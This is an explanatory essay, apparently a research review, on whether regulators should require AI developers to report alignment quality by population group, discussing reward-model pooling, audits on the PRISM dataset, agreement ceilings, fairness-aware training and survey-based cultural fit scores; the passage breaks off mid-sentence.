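# Should regulators require AI developers to report alignment quality for each population group?

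## What would be reported, and who argues for and against it

Per-group reporting would require companies that build or run language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to report alignment quality for each population group instead of one average. Alignment quality means how well a model's behaviour fits what its users want and need, including safety. A population group is a set of people who share a language, a country, a culture or a trait such as age, sex or ethnicity. Each company would test its model separately for each group and publish the results or file them with a regulator. Companies have been asked for comparable figures under American rules on medical devices, credit and hiring, and under European law on content moderation. For language models, the idea is still largely a proposal.

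### Preference tuning and the single average

The case for the duty starts from how developers train these models. A developer first trains a language model to continue text, then tunes it on human judgements. People see a prompt with two candidate answers and pick the better one. The developer uses many of these picks to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The developer then trains the language model further to produce answers that get high scores. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it produces a preference-tuned model.

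The problem arises in the reward model. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on reward models for different groups of users, describes the standard training rule, which treats the chance that a rater picks answer $a$ over answer $b$ as $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$. Here $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the picks in the pooled data as closely as possible. If 70% of raters always want the shorter answer and 30% always want the longer one, the best fit scores the shorter answer higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. A language model trained on that score will tend to give everybody short answers.

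The agreement rate is the share of people's pairwise choices that a model ranks the same way. The reward model in this example has an overall agreement rate of 70% because it matches all of the majority's choices and none of the minority's. A model that matched 70% of each group's choices would have the same overall rate, so the average alone cannot distinguish the two models.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) ran a small simulation of the problem with 60 artificial raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred answers of 20 to 35 words, another preferred 60 to 90 words, and the third preferred technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. The raters followed their group's preference 80 to 85% of the time and produced 971 comparisons. A single reward model trained on the pooled comparisons matched 46.9% of their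 choices overall. The figures by group were 56.2%, 41.2% and 40.3%, a gap of 15.9 percentage points between best and worst.

This is weak evidence about real models. The pooled model matched less than half of the raters' choices overall, which is worse than tossing a coin. Gopinadh and colleagues call the best-served group the majority, although all three groups had the same number of raters. The test set included only about fifteen raters. The researchers describe the study as diagnostic, and they did not use the reward model to tune a language model.

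Gopinadh and colleagues also sorted the raters' choices into three clusters and trained a separate reward model on each. Agreement rose to 67.9% overall, and to 63.5%, 68.8% and 73.1% for the same groups in the same order. The gap between the highest and lowest groups fell to 9.6 points. The group that previously had the highest agreement now had the lowest, even though its own figure had risen. A sensible rule would ask for the level in each group, because the gap alone would not show these changes and a developer can always narrow it by making the model worse for the group it serves best.

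The clusters also came from the raters' choices, not from demographic labels. Real preferences may not divide by age or nationality at all. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a user who is in the minority on formality, detail and style, and so gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. The paper proposes learning each person's preferences instead. If the paper is right, a table of group averages repeats the mistake of averaging across people with different preferences, only within smaller groups.

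### What the figure would measure

A rule could require developers to report how well a model fits each group's preferences, how closely it matches each group's opinions, or whether it is equally safe and useful for every group. People confuse these measures, but a model can do well on one and poorly on another.

Fit with preferences is the agreement rate just described. It is close to what developers already optimise, so they can compute it easily if they know which group each rater belongs to. But members of a group disagree with each other, so every group has an agreement ceiling, the highest rate that any single ranking could reach. A low score may therefore be due mostly to division within the group rather than to the developer's work.

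Researchers measure how well a model matches people's opinions by giving it survey questions and comparing its answers with those of a country or a demographic group. Someone may well prefer an assistant that declines to take sides on abortion, and that assistant would do well on preferences but badly on opinions. A duty to match opinions would also involve the regulator in deciding whose views a model should voice. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* draws here on the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. As it concedes, the theorem does not strictly apply to reward models, but the paper's conclusion that every way of combining conflicting preferences builds in a value choice seems right.

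Equal safety and usefulness is the simplest demand. A question about a medicine, for example, should get an equally correct and safe answer in any language. An ordinary safety score isn't enough to check this, because safety training can make a model less helpful, and the score would miss how that loss differs between languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures the loss language by language. Its measure, Safety Cost, is how often a version of the model without safety training wins a head-to-head comparison against the safety-trained version. The paper finds that the loss is larger in some languages than in English, and attributes much of it to training recipes that developers designed mainly around English.

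A rule requiring reports by group would also have to specify whether it means the users of a product or the targets of abuse, since people can need protection as either. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) scored how well models guard against harmful content aimed at different groups. In English, protection was 12.29% above the mean for content about Black people and 8.05% below it for content about disabled people. In Portuguese, the deviations were smaller, at 4.91% above and 4.07% below.

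Judgements of safety also depend on preferences. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) reports that demographic groups differ in what they judge to be safe, so averaging their ratings can discard warnings that only some raters would give. Still, disagreement about whether a joke is harmful is a different kind of disagreement from one about whether a dosage is correct. A legal duty to report seems easiest to justify for usefulness and safety on questions with checkable answers.

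### The form of the duty

Whoever drafts the rule must also decide who sees the figures. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay on American proposals, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues distinguish disclosure, where a firm informs the public, from registration, where it informs the government. Publication lets buyers, journalists and competitors use the numbers, while filing only with the government protects people whom the underlying data could expose. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that non-citizens and queer people cannot always safely tell a company who they are, and that a company that infers it may put them at greater risk of surveillance. They would let firms share demographic data only with auditors and agencies. Some people object to any counting by race or sex. Reporting by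 language largely avoids these difficulties, since a tester can write prompts in Swahili without knowing anything about users.

Regulators could require reports from either a model's developer or its deployer, the firm that builds the model into a product. Klarna, for instance, deploys OpenAI's models in its shopping assistant. A developer can run the same tests on every model before release, but often does not know who will use a model or for what purpose. A deployer knows more about its users but less about the model. Companies that sell both a model and a chatbot are both developers and deployers, so they are the easiest place to start.

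Regulators would also have to decide how the list of groups is chosen. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) draw on decades of experience in sustainability reporting to discuss AI disclosure in general. They want standard topics and formats, and the same method every year, so that readers can compare firms. That points towards a fixed list. But a list that suits one country will leave out groups that matter in another, and a firm that picks its own groups can leave out the ones it serves worst. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a paper on automated moderation, offers a compromise in which firms report by language for the populations they actually serve. The regulator would set that rule, and each firm's list would follow from its user figures.

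A rule can require only reporting, or it can also set a pass mark. The best-known pass mark is the 80% rule in American employment guidance. It uses the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured or reference group. A ratio below 0.8 is first evidence of disparate impact, the legal idea that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. Guha and colleagues use the rule to illustrate "regulatory mismatch", in which a regulation, or the conduct it produces, fails to address the harm it was meant to reduce. Firms commonly meet the 80% rule by discarding any input that correlates strongly with a protected trait. If that input was also the best predictor of job performance, the software's assessments of applicants become less accurate, and it is hard to call the result fairer. A developer required to reach a set agreement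 rate for every group could do something similar by making answers so bland that nobody strongly objects to them.

### Who wants it, and who does not

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* makes the most direct call for a legal duty, urging regulators to require platforms to include performance by language in the risk assessments they already carry out under the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. It also wants builders to publish how often their systems silence harmless speech and how often they miss real threats in each language variety, because a system can do both in the same dialect, and reducing one error may increase the other. These proposals concern moderation systems, but applying them to chatbots would be a small extension. Requests concerning demographic groups are milder. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals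 Trade-offs in Safety* asks for periodic audits of which groups dominate the preference data, which would examine the inputs to alignment rather than its quality for each group.

Governments are backing local-language models and datasets but do not yet require developers to build for those languages, test in them or remedy failures, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, leading AI companies endorsed a set of voluntary commitments, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitment on multilingual evaluation as clear, though nonbinding. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint commitment on under-served languages, also mentions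 setting benchmarks and making sure that model-makers use them.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties organisation, doubts that developers will keep voluntary promises. In comments to a California working group on advanced AI, it argued that companies measure the same thing in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare, and that some had already begun to disclose less under competitive pressure. It supports mandatory transparency only with a precise scope, a clear account of how the information will lead to change, and enough scientific detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Without these it expects "transparency-washing", token disclosures that place no burden on developers. CDT was writing about disclosure in general, but its conditions apply to per-group reporting with little adjustment, and a single line of averages by continent would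 meet none of them.

Raman and colleagues take a more qualified position. They argue that what counts as fair depends on the use, and a general-purpose model has no fixed use, since the same model may summarise patient records and help with homework. They therefore prescribe procedures rather than outcomes. They say developers should study how their training choices affect fairness and disclose which firms use their models. Deployers should disclose which social groups their users belong to, how the product personalises its answers and what people do with it, and should evaluate it before and after release. To show how a fixed target can go wrong, they give the example of a model "debiased" until it cannot produce racist language, which may be no help in finding the old clauses in American property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a house.

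Raman and colleagues do not call for developers to file a fixed table of scores by group, because they avoid naming required benchmarks. But they do want evaluations that reveal disparities in performance, and they think general correlations between a model's behaviour and group attributes are worth reporting even while the effect in use remains uncertain. With a modest extension, their position supports per-group reporting without a pass mark. They offer little evidence, though, that disclosure changes what companies do. They cite "a handful of examples" in which companies changed their practices after exposure, and they say outright that disclosure guarantees nothing.

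Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the sceptical case in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They write about disclosure of training data, so their argument must be adapted to apply to results by group. They see a specification gap between a law's purpose and what it makes firms disclose. California, for example, requires high-level summaries of training datasets, but an auditor who wanted to know whether the data represent the public would need a large random sample or the whole dataset. They also see an enforcement gap, which they illustrate with American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content, yet federal agencies gave up random sampling. Finally, they see an impact gap between providing information and changing behaviour. Buyers cannot avoid a fault by switching products if every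 product shares it, and firms can comply in unhelpful ways. After a rule on sesame, food makers listed it as an ingredient more often because over-reporting carried little risk.

The specification gap looks much narrower for results than for training data. Shen and colleagues themselves note that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model, which is a reason to ask how the model performs. Results are also easier to verify, because an outsider with access to the model and the test can repeat the test, whereas claims about training data are extremely hard to check from the model's answers. This advantage disappears when the result depends on private conversations or confidential ratings. The other two gaps are just as wide for results. Government agencies have few people who could check the figures, and a speaker of a language that every leading model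 handles badly has no better model to switch to.

Guha and colleagues raise concerns about AI regulation but do not entirely oppose this kind of reporting. They warn that values conflict once a rule becomes concrete. For example, an agency needs demographic data to find bias, but privacy law requires it to collect as little data as possible. When a presidential order told federal agencies to assess racial equity, 21 of 25 said data problems got in the way. Guha and colleagues also argue that disclosure works only if people can understand it, act on it and verify it. For those reasons, they prefer information about a system's performance to information about how it was built, and they give group-level performance statistics for medical AI as an example of what a law could require. Applying that example to chatbots requires further argument, because chatbot users often don't have a definite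 decision to make, as a doctor choosing a diagnostic tool does.

Rishi Bommasani and Daniel Ho co-wrote all three papers (Guha et al., Raman et al. and Shen et al.), so the papers are better read as one group of mostly Stanford scholars working through a problem than as three independent verdicts.

Investors object most sharply to the cost of reporting. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault writes for the venture-capital firm a16z in defence of startups, which it calls "Little Tech". He argues that because mandates carry penalties for inaccurate statements, firms must spend heavily on checking them. Large companies have lawyers for this, but a startup may not even have a general counsel, so in his view the mandate protects incumbents. He adds that different rules in fifty states would multiply the work. Perault gives no cost estimates, and the investor he speaks for has a stake in the answer. Others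 share the concern, however. Guha and colleagues observe that small federal agencies struggled more than large ones to list their own uses of AI, and Raman and colleagues would scale duties to a firm's resources. The objection applies more strongly to per-group reporting than to most disclosures, because each added language needs its own test questions and people competent to grade the answers.

Perault's constitutional argument may matter more in the United States. Courts there readily allow compelled commercial disclosures only when they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. He thinks that requiring statements about potential bias would force a developer to express a view. He argues that filing with a regulator would not avoid these limits, because a federal appeals court has applied them to reports that only the government sees. Yet he would accept a short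 fact sheet for each new base model, listing the languages it supports and its results on objective, standardised benchmarks. A benchmark score for each supported language seems close to what he would accept, although he does not propose it. A score for how faithfully a model reflects the opinions of a religious or ethnic group would be much harder to defend under his test.

Evidence could settle much of this debate. Can alignment quality be measured by group reliably enough for two competent testers to reach the same ranking? Perault's "objective" benchmarks and CDT's demand for repeatable tests both depend on this. Are population groups the right unit if people differ more within groups than between them? Does reporting change what firms do, beyond the few cases that Raman and colleagues can name? And can a firm improve its reported figures through its choice of groups, tests or model version,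 without improving the service people receive?

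## Reward models scored by demographic group

Pooling preferences can work against a minority even when nobody makes a mistake. The training rule described earlier is known as the Bradley-Terry model. Written out in full, the chance that a rater picks answer $X$ over answer $Y$ is

$$P(X \succ Y) = \frac{e^{r(X)}}{e^{r(X)} + e^{r(Y)}}$$

Each answer has one score, $r$, and the formula has no term for who is judging.

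Suppose group A supplies 80% of the comparisons between X and Y and prefers X 70% of the time. Group B supplies the other 20% and prefers X 10% of the time. The pooled share for X is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.58$, so the trained model scores X above Y by $\ln(0.58/0.42)$, or about 0.32. This ranking matches 70% of A's comparisons and 10% of B's.

More data in the same proportions would not help group B. Its members prefer Y more strongly than A's members prefer X, but the model would rank Y above X only if B supplied more than a third of the comparisons. The model would then match 90% of B's comparisons and 30% of A's.

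### An audit of nine reward models

The agreement rate turns this into a figure that a developer could report. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, define it for a group $s$ as

$$\alpha(s) = \frac{\text{pairs that the model and the user rank the same way}}{\text{all pairs that members of } s \text{ rated}}$$

The formula averages over pairs of answers, not people, so someone who rates more answers has more weight in the result. A person who rates four answers to one prompt contributes six pairs. The best-to-worst gap is the highest $\alpha$ minus the lowest.

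The ratings come from PRISM, a dataset described by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They used a crowdwork site to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey about their background and what they want from a language model, then held up to six conversations with a pool of 21 models. Some conversations were on any topic, some on the person's values and some on a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The sample leans White, Western and educated. Few public preference datasets include this much information about their raters, so most of the research on reward models and demographic groups relies on ratings from these 1,500 people.

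Li and colleagues scored nine openly available reward models against the PRISM ratings, splitting the raters by nine traits, one at a time. For each trait, the table gives the smallest and largest gap among the nine models, in percentage points, and the number of people in the smallest group compared.

| Trait | Smallest gap | Largest gap | People in smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 95 |
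| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 20 |
| Employment | 1.3 | 5.3 | 43 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 | 3 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 7.3 | 21 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 5 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 3 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 8 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 43 |

The largest gaps are between religious groups, but I would not rely on them because the comparison includes three Sikhs, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions, and groups that small produce extreme averages by chance.

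The location gaps are smaller but better supported. Even the smallest region has 43 people, and the differences are statistically significant for eight of the nine models, compared with only four for gender. All these tests probably overstate the certainty, because they count pairs rather than people, and each person supplies many pairs.

Which model looks fair can also depend on the trait chosen. The largest model in the audit, with 27 billion parameters, has the smallest age gap of the nine models (1.0 points) and the largest religion gap (16.1 points).

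Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps arise because some regions supply far more raters than others. That is plausible, but nobody can check it because the datasets behind these reward models generally do not record who the raters were. The audit shows that an outsider with a reward model and a labelled dataset can compute the figures. But all nine models are fairly small and open, so the results are weak evidence of how the private reward models behind ChatGPT or Gemini would score.

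A further test in the same paper is less convincing. The researchers asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as if it belonged to a given group, then had a reward model score the answers. Non-religious answers scored higher on average than those of any religion, and non-binary answers scored lower than male or female ones. But because GPT-4o wrote the answers, a low score may reflect a poor imitation of a group rather than a reward model that serves its members badly.

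The proposed fix, Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM), trains the reward model to give similar scores to pairs of such answers that it had scored very differently, with a penalty for moving far from its original settings. For a reward model built on Llama, the average gap across the nine traits fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points. The model's score on a standard benchmark also fell, from 91.6 to 81.8 for ordinary chat and from 92.7 to 87.5 for safety. The researchers note that without the penalty, the best solution is a model that gives every answer the same score. The gap may therefore have narrowed partly because the model became worse at telling answers apart, although they report that agreement rose for groups the original model had matched poorly.

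### Do reward models favour the same groups?

If different reward models favoured different groups, a badly served user could switch products. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys, and on PRISM. Elle scored each possible answer with the reward model, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how far these were from the percentages of a group's members who chose each answer. A result of 1 means a perfect match. This measures fit with opinions, not preferences, but it shows how the groups compare across models.

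Scores varied more between models than between groups. Against the whole PRISM sample, the best model scored 0.930 and the worst 0.732. Yet the models ranked the groups in a similar order. On the American surveys, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orders. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship. The models best matched Southerners with less formal education, contrary to the usual complaint that chatbots sound liberal and educated. Elle also instructed the reward models to take a group's point of view and found no evidence that this removed the bias.

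A shared order of groups suggests a shared cause, perhaps in the training data, and limits what switching can achieve. A regulator could also learn something from that order even where firms' absolute scores are not comparable.

Some measures would be useless for this purpose. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares the average scores that eight reward models gave to research abstracts from eight academic fields, treating each field as an occupational group. It divides the largest difference between fields by the model's average score, which produces gaps from about 10% for ArmoRM to 263% for Tülu. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave a model's rankings unchanged while shrinking the percentage to almost nothing. In the audit by Li and colleagues, the same two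 models have location gaps of 5.6 and 6.8 points.

### Whose feedback, and how developers use it

These audits examine finished reward models, while *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* varies whose feedback goes into training and examines the results. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training so that raters would see some bad ones.

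The groups rated the answers differently, and the differences depended on the quality being rated. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Gender had no significant effect on ratings of helpfulness, and age affected only those ratings.

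The researchers then tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each group's ratings. GPT-4o-mini graded the results, and its grades agreed with human experts' 85% of the time. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models tuned on men's. On emotional awareness, models tuned on feedback from liberals scored 0.049 higher than those tuned on feedback from conservatives, and models tuned on feedback from White raters scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on feedback from Black raters.

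Technical choices moved the same toxicity score further:

- Using a five-point rating scale instead of a yes-or-no one lowered toxicity by an extra 0.044.
- Keeping every rating instead of taking the majority vote lowered it by an extra 0.084.
- Training with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, lowered it by 0.139 more than a rival method did.

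The sex of the raters mattered less than any of these engineering decisions. That weakens the case for auditing only who supplied the feedback, since a developer could recruit a balanced panel and then lose much of its feedback by taking majority votes. However, the experiment measured how the models' behaviour changed, not whether women preferred the models tuned on women's ratings, so it cannot show how large an agreement gap any of these choices would cause.

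### The agreement ceiling

Suppose group A splits 90/10 on every pair of answers and group B splits 65/35. A model that always ranks each group's majority choice first scores 90% with A and 65% with B, a gap of 25 points, even though neither score could be higher. Suppose another model scores 75% with A and 65% with B. The gap shrinks to 10 points and B still looks like the neglected group, but only A's score is below its maximum, by 15 points.

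A raw agreement rate therefore means little without the ceiling. Estimating the ceiling requires several members of a group to judge the same pair, which PRISM lacks because participants wrote their own prompts and rated the answers to them. The gaps in the audit of nine reward models could reflect neglect of some groups, disagreement within groups, or that some groups ask questions whose answers are harder to rank.

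People who judge the same answers often disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, raters gave differing scores in 85.3% of cases. The study also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. For toxicity, alpha was 0.44 among Black raters, 0.35 among White raters, and 0.38 among both women and men. On these numbers, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy might differ somewhat between Black and White raters, but disagreement within groups would poorly explain a gap in accuracy between women and men.

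A model can match raters' preferences more often than the raters agree with each other. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) reports that annotators of a widely used dataset agree about 63% of the time, and takes this as the limit for a model. If a share $p$ of people prefer the more popular answer, two random people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a model that picks that answer matches a share $p$ of them. With a 75/25 split on every pair of answers, two people agree about 63% of the time, but the best model reaches 75%. If people are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit is 63%. A developer that reported rater agreement as the limit could therefore claim to have reached it when its model was up to 12 points short.

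Retraining offers a more direct test. If a model trained on a group's own data matches new members of that group much better, the old score could have been higher. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, did this for seven countries in PRISM, testing on people whose data was not used in training. Their starting model agreed with 51.6% of Mexican users' choices, barely better than chance, and with 64.1% of South Africans'. Training on each country's data with their method raised these figures to 63.4% and 64.2%. Mexico's low score looks like neglect that the developer could have fixed, while South Africa had almost nothing to gain from retraining. The Mexican test set could have included at most about twenty people, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but a regulator could ask for the same test on a larger sample.

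### Are groups the right unit?

Disagreement within groups raises the doubt from the start of the debate that individuals differ too much for group averages to mean anything. The PRISM data allow a rough answer. Li and colleagues tested whether each trait is associated with differences in what people say they want from a model. The strongest links were between gender and the importance of safety, religion and the importance of the model reflecting one's values, and location and the importance of creativity. Their p-values are tiny, but with some 1,400 people even a weak link produces one. For gender and safety, the p-value corresponds to a test statistic of about 71. Dividing that by the number of people gives 0.05, so gender accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ranking of people's answers. The other two links are about the same size, and most of the rest are weaker.

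That leaves some 95% to other traits, individual differences and noise. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern in what people talk about. Identity had some significant links with the choice of topic, but people of varied backgrounds contributed to every topic. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised tuning, prints the record of one participant whose values would be hard to guess from his demographic details. He is a retired man aged 55 to 64, never married, with vocational education, and he says it matters to him that people work together, because they are stronger in unity.

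PRISM may understate the differences, however, because people can only choose between the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces Meta's Community Alignment dataset, argues that the answers in PRISM are too alike for standard methods to learn differing values from them. The study compared 21 leading models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' answers varied much less than the people's preferences. If all four answers to a question about divorce express the same liberal view, a conservative and a liberal may well both pick the best-written one. Community Alignment has samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country, so it is better suited than PRISM to separating the effect of a trait from the effect of an unbalanced sample.

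Small average differences between groups can also hide large ones on particular topics. Suppose two groups both split 80/20 in the same direction on 95% of questions and in opposite directions on the remaining 5%, which concern the end of life. A model that always picks the larger group's majority answer matches 80% of that group's choices and 77% of the smaller group's. The averages differ by only three points, but on end-of-life questions the model matches 80% of the larger group's choices and 20% of the smaller group's.

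*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses the traits of a country's population to predict how its people will answer a question. Adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender reduced the distance between predicted and actual answers by 0.199 on one benchmark and by 0.023 on another. Adding education as well made almost no further difference on either. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that in PRISM, people under 45 rated toxic answers and answers that told personal stories lower than older people did.

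Such differences can change which product a group would choose. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model's user ranking within an age group differed from its ranking in the whole sample by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Age had the largest effect in this study but some of the smallest gaps in the audit of nine reward models, so a regulator could not choose a short list of important traits from either study alone.

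The evidence favours reporting by group and topic over a single average for each group. A trait that explains 5% of preferences is a poor guide to what any one person wants, and a reporting duty should not push developers to treat it as one. Scores broken down by that trait can still reveal that a model is failing many people in the same way. A finer breakdown leaves fewer people in each cell, which increases sampling error.

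### What a developer could do about a gap

The simplest remedy is to change whose ratings count. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) selects a representative panel from the PRISM raters by lot, as some citizens' assemblies do, and trains on the panel's preferences. This corrects a skewed sample but doesn't help a group that really is a small share of the population, like B in the opening example. *MixDPO* (2026) instead changes the training rule to allow for preferences of differing strength.

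Other methods directly protect the worst-served group. Group Robust Preference Optimization, which Oh and colleagues discuss as an alternative to their own approach, minimises the training error of whichever group has the highest error. In the opening example, this gives X and Y equal scores, because raising either score would increase one group's error above the other's. Neither group is then worse off than the other, but the model no longer ranks the answers. A single reward model cannot do better for both groups when they want opposite things.

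A developer can also set a limit on the gap between groups. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) add a training penalty that grows as the groups' results diverge, and they prove a bound on the gap that remains. Part of that bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest group's sample size, so halving that part takes four times as much data from that group. Developers therefore have a reason to collect more ratings from the group with the least data.

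Collecting preference labels from each group need not be very expensive. Galatolo and Beloucif train a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity using 500 labelled pairs or fewer, then use it to label about 50,000 more pairs for tuning. This worked better than tuning directly on the same 500 labels. They ran the tuning experiments on mainstream datasets, so it is reasonable to hope, but not yet shown, that the method would help an under-served group. They also found that ordinary alignment training makes a model's internal activity differ less between answers that PRISM users liked and disliked, so an aligned model may be a poor substitute for the missing raters.

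Separate reward models avoid the compromise. Oh and colleagues started each country model from the same general model and trained it mainly on pairs that the general model ranked differently from local users. They gave less weight to the most extreme differences in case those were errors or harmful. In the opening example, separate models would match 70% of A's choices and 90% of B's, the highest rate possible for each group. But the company would have to know each user's group or let users choose a model.

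## Scores of cultural fit based on opinion surveys

For many countries, PRISM has only a handful of raters, while opinion surveys have much larger samples. The World Values Survey (WVS), an academic project that began in 1981, questions more than 1,000 people per country about religion, politics, family and work. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) counts over 2,000 questions on similar topics in the Global Attitudes surveys run by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Researchers can put the same questions to a language model and score how well its answers fit a population's opinions. This score does not measure which of a model's answers that population prefers.

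### From a questionnaire to a score

The researcher first discards questions that make no sense for a model, such as those about the respondent's last twelve months. The researcher then obtains the model's distribution of answers to each remaining question. Some researchers use the probability the model assigns to each option, some sample many answers and count them, and others ask the model to state the percentages. Finally, the researcher computes the distance between the model's distribution and the population's for each question, and averages the distances.

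The simplest measure is the total variation distance. If a share $P_i$ of the population and a share $M_i$ of the model's answers fall on option $i$, it is

$$d(P, M) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - M_i|$$

Suppose a population splits 40/30/20/10 between "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree", while the model's answers split 10/60/20/10. The shares differ by 0.3 on each of the first two options and match on the others, so the distance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3$. This means 30% of the model's answers would have to change to match the population's.

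This formula ignores the order of the options. A model that split 10/30/20/40 would also be 0.3 away, even though it moved 30% of the answers from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Many studies therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of answers moved by the number of steps they move. Dividing this by the three steps between the extremes gives 0.1 for the first model and 0.3 for the second. Subtracting these from 1 gives fit scores of 0.9 and 0.7.

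Such scores look more impressive than they are, because a model that gave every option 25% would score 0.83 in this example without any information about the population.

### Which countries the models fit

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) used this score to compare seven models with 66 countries and territories on 144 WVS questions. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, at 0.853. Its six best-matched countries scored about 0.89 to 0.90 and its six worst about 0.79 to 0.82, with a gap of 0.11 between the best and the worst. Across the models, fit was high for the United States, Chile, Thailand, Canada, Mongolia and Slovakia, and low for Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes the same study as covering 64 countries, with Northern Ireland among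 the best matched, but the study does not name Northern Ireland among its high scorers.

Developers do not seem to favour their own countries. China was among the six countries that DeepSeek-R1 matched worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested one small model each from the United States, Poland and China on all three populations, and the Chinese model's fit with China was the worst of the nine.

The high scores for Mongolia and Slovakia are surprising. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned about these countries indirectly, from regional media. Another possible explanation is that people there simply hold fairly typical opinions. When Liu and colleagues scored the average human distribution as if it were a model, it fitted Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia even better than DeepSeek-R1 did. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models portrayed different countries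 as similar to one another, and near the middle of nearly every scale. A low score for Egypt therefore partly reflects how far Egyptian opinion is from the average. A useful report would include the score of the human average beside the model's.

Tuning also contributes to the pattern. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) compared nine open models before and after tuning, using questions from the WVS and Pew. Before tuning, all nine models' answers agreed more with those of Nigerians than with those of Americans, and after tuning the order was reversed. Developers can change how they tune a model more easily than they can change the text available on the web.

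Liu and colleagues asked for percentages based on "your understanding of how humans may respond", so a model's answers are guesses about people in general. Those guesses resemble Americans' answers more than Egyptians', but they are weak evidence about what the same model would tell an Egyptian who asked for advice on a divorce.

### Language and framing

Liu and colleagues repeated the test in eight other languages for ten countries. Averaged over the seven models, the score for China rose from 0.809 with English prompts to 0.833 with Chinese ones, and the score for Germany rose from 0.835 to 0.858 with German ones. Adding instructions and examples had a larger effect. DeepSeek-R1's score for China rose from 0.817 with a plain English prompt to 0.898 when the researchers wrote in Chinese, told it to answer as a Chinese person and showed it five real Chinese answer distributions. That was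 level with its score for the country it matched best.

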